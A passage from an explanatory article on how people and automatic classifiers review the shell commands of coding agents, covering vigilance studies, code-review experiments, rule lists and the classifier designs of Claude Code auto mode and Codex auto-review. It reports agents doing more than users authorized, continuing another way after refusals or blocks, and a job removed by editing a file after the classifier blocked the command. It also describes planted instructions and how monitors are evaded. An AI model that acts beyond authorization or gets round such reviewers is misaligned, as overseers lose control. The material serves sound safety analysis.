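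Showing people fewer prompts didn't make them stricter. A second group saw only the 10 actions that a model had picked for review, which included all 7 excessive ones, and blocked 53.9% of the excessive ones. A third group set standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. But the study took about 11 minutes, perhaps too little time for fatigue to build up in any group.

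People in these two studies stopped far more unsafe requests than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks and participants differed too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason is that unsafe requests were common in both studies, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

### Why people miss rare dangers

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more signs of submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his test, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported when it made an occasional double jump. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to the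 National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also helped considerably. Telling users to read every permission prompt carefully is therefore unlikely to achieve much, but regular breaks might help.

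A permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers, unlike a double jump, which is over in a moment. In this respect the prompt is more like an X-ray in a screening program, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts with the older vigilance tests. Even with unlimited time, people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. One dangerous command in a session of 50 to 100 prompts is about as rare as the targets in the 1% condition.

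Training doesn't remove the problem, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that radiologists and airport security officers have it too. One explanation it gives is that people get used to responding "nothing here" and do so too quickly. Approving prompt after prompt could easily produce the same habit. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

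Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. This also increased false alarms. A harness could similarly show fake dangerous commands from time to time, but users would probably start refusing harmless ones more often.

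Researchers disagree about what exactly gets worse during a long watch. People may lose some of their ability to tell signals from everything else, or they may simply demand stronger evidence before they react. The second can be a reasonable response to learning how rare the signals are. Signal detection theory separates the two by using false alarms as well as correct detections. For permission prompts, its measure of the ability to discriminate would be:

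d′ = z(share of dangerous commands refused) − z(share of harmless commands refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Suppose that Anthropic's testers refused 4% of harmless commands early in a session, a number invented for this example. Together with the reported 17%, that gives a d′ of about 0.8. The later figure of 5% then has two possible readings:

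- If testers had become reluctant to refuse anything, and now refused only 0.7% of harmless commands, d′ would still be 0.8. They could tell the commands apart as well as before.
- If they still refused 4% of harmless commands, d′ would be about 0.1. They would be refusing almost at random.

More caution would help in the first case but would mostly stop harmless commands in the second. The published results fit both cases because they don't include how often testers blocked harmless commands.

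Security researchers describe a related effect, habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate, and a 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, which found that the design of a browser warning strongly affected whether it worked. A prompt that looks different for dangerous commands might hold people's attention better, but the harness would first have to identify those commands.

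### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands.

Anthropic contrasts how users treat commands with how they treat plans, which Claude can present for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, so they are willing to say no. But a plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in ordinary language. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they see a danger.

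Many commands run without an approval prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)`. It's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad as allowing everything, because a Python script can delete any file that its user can. 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

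Zhong and colleagues give a reason why users turn prompts off altogether, which is that the alternative is to answer hundreds in a session.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

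These percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, 24 harmful sessions are 6.3% of 381 flagged sessions but 2.4% of 1,000. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode would look safer even with the same amount of harm. The users may also have differed, since auto mode was optional at the time and people working on production systems may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show that changing modes prevents harm.

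### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than they appear from these numbers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. The share who said they had become less careful over time was also 33.6%, which is probably an underestimate because people were judging themselves.

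The interviews suggest why. One practitioner said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third said they approved things without much thought when rushing to finish.

In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, and it would help with a command like `rm -rf /`, but less with a deletion that the user expects, such as the removal of an empty folder after its contents have moved.

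About a third of participants (31.8%) check which file the request names, and a quarter focus on the command or its title. Checking the file name can catch a wrong target, but not a quoting error like the one that emptied a C: drive in June 2026.

Careful reading sometimes pays off. One interviewee recalled an agent asking to delete the C: drive, and said they ask why a proposed deletion is needed and prefer to do it themselves. But when the same person once refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way, and they couldn't tell whether the new approach respected their refusals.

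### What only the user knows

The strongest reason to keep asking people is that they know what they want. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that proposes to delete every `.tmp` file in a project. Whether this is safe depends on how the user works and what those files contain. The request may not mention either, and a better model can't recover information that nobody gave it. Wang and colleagues also note that an attacker who can mislead the agent through text it reads may be able to mislead a second model that checks the agent.

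Anthropic's own tests support part of this argument. Anthropic reports that in most of the classifier's misses that it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Users are in a much better position to know what they agreed to. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

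Knowing the goal helps users most when the agent has misunderstood it, as in the many reports of wrong goals and wrong scope that Zhong and colleagues collected. It helps much less when the agent understands the goal but makes an error in the quoting or the path. It doesn't help at all if the user approves the command without reading it, as many of the 910 testers probably did.

After the experiment, Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The testers' poor results don't contradict this advice, because an engineer about to change a live database has a lot to lose and is usually making one decision rather than dozens in a row. The engineer can also take the time to check which database the command will reach before approving it.

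## How many defects careful code reviewers find

In experiments on code review, developers often found only about half of the defects in the code they read, even though they knew their job was to find them and had minutes or hours to do it. Every defect was visible in the code they were given, but the error in many harmful shell commands isn't visible in the command itself.

### Reading a program against its specification

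Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared reading code with testing it. They recruited 42 students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. Four programs of 145 to 365 lines contained 34 faults between them. Each person worked on three of the programs and used a different method on each:

- In code reading, they worked out what each small part did, combined these into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification.
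- In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification, ran the program and checked its output.
- In structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every statement run, and checked the output against the specification afterwards.

On average, people found 50% of a program's faults, and individual results ranged from none to all. The professionals did best by reading the code, even though it had no comments. They found 5.1 faults per program that way, or about 60%, compared with 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. They spent an average of 2.75 hours on each program.

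Across the three methods, the professionals also estimated that they had found 75% of the faults, but they had found only 50%. Code readers' estimates correlated most closely with their actual results, but the correlation would be just as high if every reader had overestimated by the same amount.

The testers reported only 70% of the faults that their own test output revealed. One program printed an error message containing "word to long", and about three-quarters of the testers whose output included it didn't report the misspelling. Some may have thought that spelling didn't count, but the result still suggests that people will miss some errors even when they can see what a program does.

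Code readers found just under half of the interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it. Functional testing found 31% and structural testing about 25%. A shell command that assumes a folder exists has a similar fault. But the code readers could see the other parts of the program, while a permission prompt doesn't show what is on the disk.

### Short changes and long ones

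Developers today mostly review changes to a program, not whole programs. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli) reports an experiment in which 50 people, 46 of them professionals, reviewed three changes to a text editor whose code they had never worked on. The researchers had added nearly all the defects.

| Change | Lines shown | Average defects found | Average time | Time per line |
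|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 1.8 of 3 (59%) | 8.5 min | 16 s |
| Large A | 490 | 3.2 of 9 (35%) | 23.9 min | 3 s |
| Large B | 233 | 3.5 of 10 (35%) | 26.9 min | 7 s |

The large changes might have contained harder defects, so Baum and colleagues also compared defects of the same kind across the changes. In the small change, the code passed the old and new positions in the wrong order to a function that moves a table column, and 76% of the reviewers noticed. Large change A contained two swaps of this kind, and only 38% and 32% of the same reviewers found them.

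This is encouraging for command review because commands are short and can contain the same mistake. `rsync -a --delete site/ backup/` makes the backup match the website. If the two folders are swapped, the command makes the website match the backup, which deletes every file added to the site since the last backup. A reviewer who knows which folder `rsync` copies from can see the mistake by reading the command.

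To notice swapped arguments in code, a reviewer has to compare the call with the function's definition. Reviewers with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, found more defects of this type, but the correlation was weak (0.24), and there was almost no correlation for other defects. Review time was the best predictor of the total number of defects found. Each additional 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect, though this doesn't prove that slower reading would help everyone.

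Some agent errors also span two commands, as when `export DIR=/tmp/out` and `rm -r $DIR/*` run in separate shells. Baum's reviewers could scroll back to compare two pieces of code, but a user at a permission prompt may have to remember a command from several prompts ago.

Baum and colleagues also tested whether arranging related pieces of a change together makes review more efficient. The result was inconclusive, partly because they had fewer participants than planned.

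Reviewers got worse as the session went on. They spent 30 minutes on the first large change and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0. Different people saw the two changes in different orders, so the drop probably reflects tiredness or impatience more than differences in the code.

Reviewers also miss more bugs later in a single review. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) report in *Does Order Matter?* that reviewers in an earlier experiment with 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. *First Come First Served* (2022) suggests two explanations: attention declines during the review, and the first files use up the reviewer's working memory. Reading everything once before studying the details may help. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* summarizes eye-tracking experiments in which people who spent longer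 on a first read-through found the defect faster.

Reading through one command for the first time takes seconds, so a defect's position should matter less, though it could still matter in a long command or a cleanup script. In the deletion that LovesWorkin reported, the tilde was the last of four targets.

### Familiar errors and unfamiliar ones

How often reviewers find an error also depends on whether they have seen one like it before. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people a change of about 140 lines to software for managing employees' vacations. The change had two versions, and both used outside input without checking it.

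The first version had an SQL injection vulnerability. It built a database query by placing the user's text between quotation marks, so text containing a quotation mark could change the query. The second version used a number without checking its range, and a negative number gave the user an unintended benefit.

After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and let those who had missed it look again:

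| Result | SQL injection (80 people) | Unchecked number (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Both errors have the same cause and a similar fix. But SQL injection appears in textbooks and a well-known comic strip, and participants said they recognized it. One called it a "school example". The unchecked number doesn't match a well-known pattern, so reviewers had to work out for themselves what a user might do with it.

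The warning helped nearly half of the people who had missed the SQL injection to find it, and about one in eight of those who had missed the unchecked number. Some people in the second group mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had planted to check effort, for the vulnerability. A reviewer who has found one suspicious thing may believe they have dealt with the warning.

Dangerous commands probably also vary in how easily reviewers recognize them. Many developers would see the danger in `rm -rf /`, the textbook example, or in a stray `~`, but far fewer would see it in `\"` in a PowerShell command.

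In an earlier experiment on SQL injection, cited by Braz and colleagues, none of the 30 hired developers found all seven known vulnerabilities in a small web application. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater readiness to object. The same problem makes the refusal rates of Anthropic's testers hard to interpret.

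### Telling reviewers what to look for

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether instructions or checklists would help reviewers find vulnerabilities. Its 150 participants reviewed a 160-line change with two vulnerabilities. The program wrote the user's password to a log file if a database error occurred, and it scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method.

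One group received ordinary review instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security, and two of those groups also received a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 questions, including some that didn't apply to the code. The shorter one had seven questions, all relevant, and covered both vulnerabilities.

| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
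|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 relevant questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Telling reviewers to look for security problems roughly tripled the share who found the MD5 problem and raised the share who found the password about fifteenfold. Only one person had noticed the password without the instruction, and that person worked at a bank that sends its staff warning emails about sensitive data in logs. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of shares.

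The checklists added no measurable benefit. Even with a short checklist that covered the exact problems, more than half of the reviewers missed the logged password. Among reviewers who had the security instruction but no checklist, the most common explanation for missing the password was oversight, while the most common explanation for missing the MD5 problem was a lack of knowledge.

The same paper reports mixed results from earlier studies of checklists. In one, students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms as students without one. Another student experiment found no significant difference in efficiency, and two studies of requirements documents found no difference in the number of defects detected.

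Without the security instruction, many of Braz's reviewers were looking for other problems, such as poor structure or code that was hard to read. Telling people what to look for can correct that, but it may do little for someone who already knows but has stopped paying attention. This is consistent with Mackworth's finding that urging people to be especially attentive didn't help, because those participants already knew what signal they were waiting for.

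### What review finds in everyday projects

Outside experiments, most of what code reviewers find would not make a program fail. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 75% of the defects found in review were problems that make code harder to maintain or extend. In their 2021 paper, Braz and colleagues cite research showing that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, concerned possible security flaws. They also cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects that concluded review reduces security bugs, which it can do even if reviewers miss most of them.

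Bacchelli (2022) cites a survey in which about 70% of developers spent two to eight hours a week reviewing code. That time serves other purposes besides finding defects, such as spreading knowledge of the code within a team.

Rahman and colleagues examined 330,343 pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer proposes for a project, to see how review relates to later bugs. The odds that any given file would receive a comment fell by about 8.7% with each additional file in the pull request, or by about 60% over ten additional files.

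Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Commenting may do little to prevent bugs, or reviewers may comment most on the files that are already the most troublesome. The measure of later bugs is also crude, since even in the first position it counted 57% of files as needing a fix.

Pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later fixes, lower even than very small ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may not give the reviewer enough context. Another possibility is that small changes are often repairs to code that already breaks a lot. If missing context is the cause, the problem is worse for a permission prompt, which may show one line and no surrounding code.

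### What carries over to commands

Reviewers in Baum's experiment did best on the small change, where they spent about 16 seconds per line. At that pace, 50 one-line commands would take less than 14 minutes. Lack of time alone therefore doesn't rule out careful review of short commands. But a line of shell can be denser than a line of Java, and agents sometimes join several commands or propose whole scripts.

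The detection rates from these experiments apply best to errors that a reader can find using only the command's text and the shell's rules. In all the experiments described above with planted or known errors and published code, the reviewers were shown everything they needed. Baum and colleagues hid the rest of the editor's code because no one needed it to find the defects. A reviewer can notice that two arguments are in the wrong order without looking at a disk, but can't tell whether `rm -rf "$HOME"` is a mistake just by reading it carefully.

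The experiments may also make reviewers look better than they are. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the 2022 security experiment finished it, and 50 of the 92 who submitted the first review in Baum's study completed all three. Those who stayed were probably more diligent than average. Defects were also much more common than in normal work, and one of Baum's participants said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad."

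Reviewing unfamiliar code is hard, but a user who has worked on a project for years knows which folders matter and may immediately notice a wrong one if its name appears in the command.

When a code reviewer overlooks a bug, a test or another reviewer may still catch it, and the team can usually restore the earlier code, so code review is useful even if it finds only half of the defects. But a user who catches half of the destructive commands lets the other half run, and some of those will delete files that have no backup.

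Basili and Selby's testers could also run a program on inputs they chose and look at the results. The equivalent test for a shell command is to run it, which is what the reviewer is deciding whether to allow.

### Would a checklist repair command review?

The 2022 experiment suggests that a harness could improve review by telling users what kind of danger to look for. "Check whether this deletes anything outside the project" is more useful than "review carefully". But every participant received vulnerable code, while most permission prompts show harmless commands.

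Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that a reminder raises the share users catch from 21% to 61%, the same improvement the experiment found for MD5. Among 10,000 commands, users would stop 4 more of the 10 dangerous ones. If the reminder also made them refuse another 1% of harmless commands, they would stop about 100 more of those. That is 25 unnecessary refusals for each additional dangerous command stopped, which may be worthwhile if it saves a home directory. However, the experiment measured the reminder's effect on a single review, and users who see the same reminder 10,000 times are unlikely to keep responding to it.

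A more specific checklist could cover errors that most people don't know about. These questions come from the file losses described earlier:

| Question | Loss it might have prevented | Can the command's text answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an unquoted `~`? | LovesWorkin's home directory | Yes |
| Does PowerShell pass a deletion to `cmd`? | The C: drive emptied in June 2026 | Yes, if the reviewer knows the outer shell |
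| What is the variable's value now? | The `HOME` deletions of July 2026 | No |
| Where did the previous command create the folder? | The files that Gemini CLI misplaced | No |
| Does the folder contain links? | The 48,000 files deleted through junctions | No |

For the first two questions, a checklist could give the reviewer knowledge they lack. A program could look for the same patterns without getting tired, so there is less need for a person to do it.

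The other three questions require checks on the machine. A checklist may remind people to run those checks, but it also turns one approval into several tasks. The harness could save people some of that work by running the checks itself and showing the results in the approval prompt.

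## Automatic classifiers that judge a command's risk

A program applies the same check to the thousandth command as to the first, and system administrators relied on such programs long before coding agents existed. Early classifiers compare each command with a list of rules, and later ones learn from commands that people have labeled. The newest use a language model to evaluate the command together with the user's request. In Anthropic's experiment, a language-model classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did. Classifiers do worse when the danger depends on what the user meant or on what is on the disk.

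### Rule lists and ShellCheck

Companies with large computer systems often make their engineers connect through an intermediate machine, called a bastion host, which checks each command before passing it on. *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures* (Notaro, Haeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual check as a list of rules naming the commands that may run (an allow list) or may not (a deny list). Coding agents have similar lists. For example, Codex's `untrusted` setting lets it run only known-safe read operations without asking, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation.

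Every list needs a default for commands that match no rule. Blocking them can hold up an engineer during an outage, while allowing them lets new dangers through. Small differences in syntax also change the risk, as these pairs from Notaro and colleagues show:

| Low risk | High risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| `time ls` | `time kill -9 12345` | `time` measures how long another command takes; on the right, that command kills a process |
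| `echo 'kill 7890'` | ``echo `kill 7890` `` | Single quotes make the shell print the text; backticks make it run the text |
| `rm 2023-04-21_12:45:67.log` | `rm -rf /bin/*` | The left command deletes a log, the right one the system's programs |

A rule that allows everything beginning with `echo` would let through the second dangerous command. Narrow deny rules can also miss dangerous commands. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of 22 patterns that blocked none of 329 harmless commands but caught only 38 of 220 dangerous ones (17%). String filters can also be evaded, and *CARE* cites a 2025 flaw of this kind in Claude Code's own checks.

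ShellCheck, a program that looks for mistakes in shell scripts without running them, is built on much more knowledge of the shell than a simple list is. Its warning *SC2115* covers the error that emptied Steam users' disks. The warning's page uses Steam's line, `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, as its example and recommends the fix described earlier, `"${STEAMROOT:?}/"*`. If the path comes from another command's output, the page recommends storing that output in a variable first, because even a simple command can fail and return nothing.

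ShellCheck can't determine whether `STEAMROOT` will be empty, so it gives the same warning on a machine where the line is safe. The warning would be a poor basis for blocking commands, but an agent that receives it as advice can make a small edit and carry on.

Another ShellCheck warning flags variables that a script never assigns. It covers only names with a lowercase letter, because names in capitals conventionally come from the environment, so neither `DIR` nor `HOME` would trigger it. ShellCheck also deliberately doesn't try to work out dynamically assigned values. Neither warning would have helped with the `HOME` deletions of July 2026, because the variable was set and its value caused the problem.

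### Models trained on command lines

Notaro and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, replaced the rules with a small version of BERT, a language model better suited to sorting text than writing it. They first trained it on 71,164 Bash scripts from GitHub, where it learned the shell's syntax by filling in hidden words and predicting which command came next. They then trained it to sort commands into three classes (safe, risky and blocked) using 47,158 commands from the company's cloud systems. The labels came from an existing rule list, and experts corrected them.

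The model caught 91.6% of the dangerous commands in the test set, and 97.2% of the commands it flagged were dangerous. The second figure is higher than it would be for a coding agent, because about a fifth of the test commands were dangerous, a larger share than an agent would run. These figures imply that the model flagged about 0.7% of the safe commands. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, the model would flag about 92 dangerous commands and 700 safe ones out of 100,000, so only about one flag in nine would be right.

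The blocked class, for commands that must never run, made up 0.3% of the data. The model caught 87.5% of these commands, but a test set of about 4,700 commands would contain only around 14 of them, so a single one could change the result by about 7 percentage points.

Other models of this generation were built to detect intruders. Liu and Buford (2023), in *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT*, trained one at JPMorgan Chase to flag unusual shell sessions. *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model* (2024) describes another, trained on a week of commands from about 100,000 cloud machines. An agent's mistakes are harder to detect this way because a command that deletes the wrong build folder looks much like one that deletes the right folder.

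Huawei's model scores each command from its text alone. It gives `rm -r $DIR/*` the same score regardless of the value of `DIR`, and it can't identify `rm -r src` as a mistake when the user asked the agent to clear `build`. A classifier needs the user's request to catch that mistake.

### How auto mode reviews a command

Claude Code's auto mode gives a language model that request. Anthropic illustrates it with a case adapted from its own incident log. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in Git. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and proposes a command that deletes every branch matching a pattern. Auto mode handles the command as follows:

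1. Claude Code checks whether the action needs a review. Tools that can't change anything run immediately, and so do commands that match a narrow allow rule. File edits inside the project also skip the classifier, on the grounds that the user can review them through version control. The deletion is a shell command, so it goes to the classifier.
2. In the fast stage, the classifier answers yes or no to blocking, without any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to lean toward blocking. If the answer is no, the command runs.
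3. If the answer is yes, the reasoning stage gives the same model the same text, but asks it to think the decision through. It compares the action with more than 20 block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
4. Here the classifier should block the command, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block.

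After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

Auto mode ignores allow rules that could let arbitrary code run, such as `Bash(python:*)`. Otherwise, users who wrote such rules to avoid prompts would also exempt their riskiest commands from the classifier. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a project can't turn on auto mode through its own settings files, and that version 2.1.283 made auto mode the built-in starting mode on every plan. That would include the Enterprise accounts that previously started with manual approval.

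The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's messages to the user, the description attached to each command, and all output from commands and other tools.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had already approved a deletion. It removes tool output because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic restored both, the classifier did worse on its test of overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read. The classifier missed the least when the user's messages were removed as well, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

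Withholding command output from the classifier also hides facts about the machine. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. If a directory listing showed a link to a shared folder, the agent could see the link but the classifier couldn't. The classifier can still see earlier commands, which is how it notices that none of them set the variable in `rm -rf "$VAR"`.

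Sub-agents need an extra check because their instructions come from another agent but look like a user's request. The classifier therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the sub-agent's actions again when the sub-agent finishes. The later review can only add a warning, since the actions have already happened.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The last column is a calculation from the published figures:

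| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |

The middle row matters most for agent errors, because these were real attempts to do more than the user had authorized. It is also the least certain. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to about 9 of the 52 actions. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a percentage, is:

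(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this gives 0.196 ± 0.102, or about 9% to 30%. The classifier might miss one such action in eleven or almost one in three. In the later experiment with paid testers it missed 11%, which lies inside this interval, so the two results don't show that it improved. (The 6.6% for the fast stage isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

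The interval accounts only for chance, not for how Anthropic found the 52 actions, which came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may be harder for a classifier to detect too.

The reasoning stage makes the classifier miss more dangerous actions but prevents many false blocks. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the rates for overeager actions, the fast stage alone would stop about nine of them and block around 850 harmless ones. With both stages, auto mode would stop about eight and block 40 harmless ones. The agent usually needs one more attempt after a false block, but 850 false blocks would slow it down considerably.

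In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" and the agent proposed a force-push, which replaces the history on the server. The request was related to the action but didn't mention replacing history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

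The agent could settle these cases by asking the user a specific question, such as "Do you want to replace the history on the server?" Knowing more about the shell or the disk wouldn't settle them. The question is easier to answer than a prompt showing `git push --force`. A system that asks it only when consent is in doubt would interrupt people much less often than manual approval does.

### What Anthropic added later

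By August 2026, Anthropic had started giving the classifier some information about the state of the machine. Before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work runs, such as `git reset --hard`, the classifier now receives the output of `git status`, which lists changed files not saved in a commit. Previously, the classifier could not distinguish a command that would discard nothing from one that would discard a week of work, because the text of the command is the same in both cases.

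The addition covers only what Git reports. An ordinary `git status` leaves out files that the project tells Git to ignore, which often include the `.env` files that hold credentials. `git clean -fdx` deletes the ignored files as well.

Auto mode also checks whether the destination of a `git push` is public, private or trusted, since the same command can be routine or leak a company's code. Sending data or secrets outside is now a "hard deny". The classifier should never approve it, even if the user asks, so it no longer has to judge consent for this category. A user who still wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

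Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

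### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Auto mode did much worse when the user's request left room for error. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some named the exact target, while others said only that something "could use attention". The environment always contained similar targets that the user had not authorized. In April 2026 they reported these results for the 253 actions that changed something:

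| Actions | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. In one example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel a job belonging to the wrong ticket, but the agent could remove the same job by editing `jobs.json`. Version control can undo a mistaken edit to source code, but it helps less when the file controls running jobs.

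Ji and colleagues caution that their 81.0% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. Their setup also made file edits more likely, since the agents often couldn't find the normal command for a task, but the 70.3% excludes those edits. A likely reason for the 70.3% is that the classifier doesn't receive tool output, so it may not see the list showing who owns each job.

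### Codex's reviewer

OpenAI's equivalent reviews far fewer actions. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, and a separate Codex agent reviews only requests to go beyond it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these requests include commands that ask for wider permissions, blocked network connections, file edits outside the permitted folders, some actions in connected apps, and visits to new websites.

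*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280, and the other 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

The reviewer receives more context than auto mode's classifier. Along with the user's messages and the agent's actions, it gets relevant tool output and the agent's updates to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. This exposes it to persuasion and planted instructions, which Anthropic tries to prevent. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, such as listing a folder before approving its deletion. In principle, this lets it learn things that the command's text doesn't show, but OpenAI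 notes that it rarely does so.

In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer let most of the additional cases through because it judged them not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed with that judgment.

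The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. Users approve some dangerous requests, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%, and that figure isn't exactly a false-block rate.

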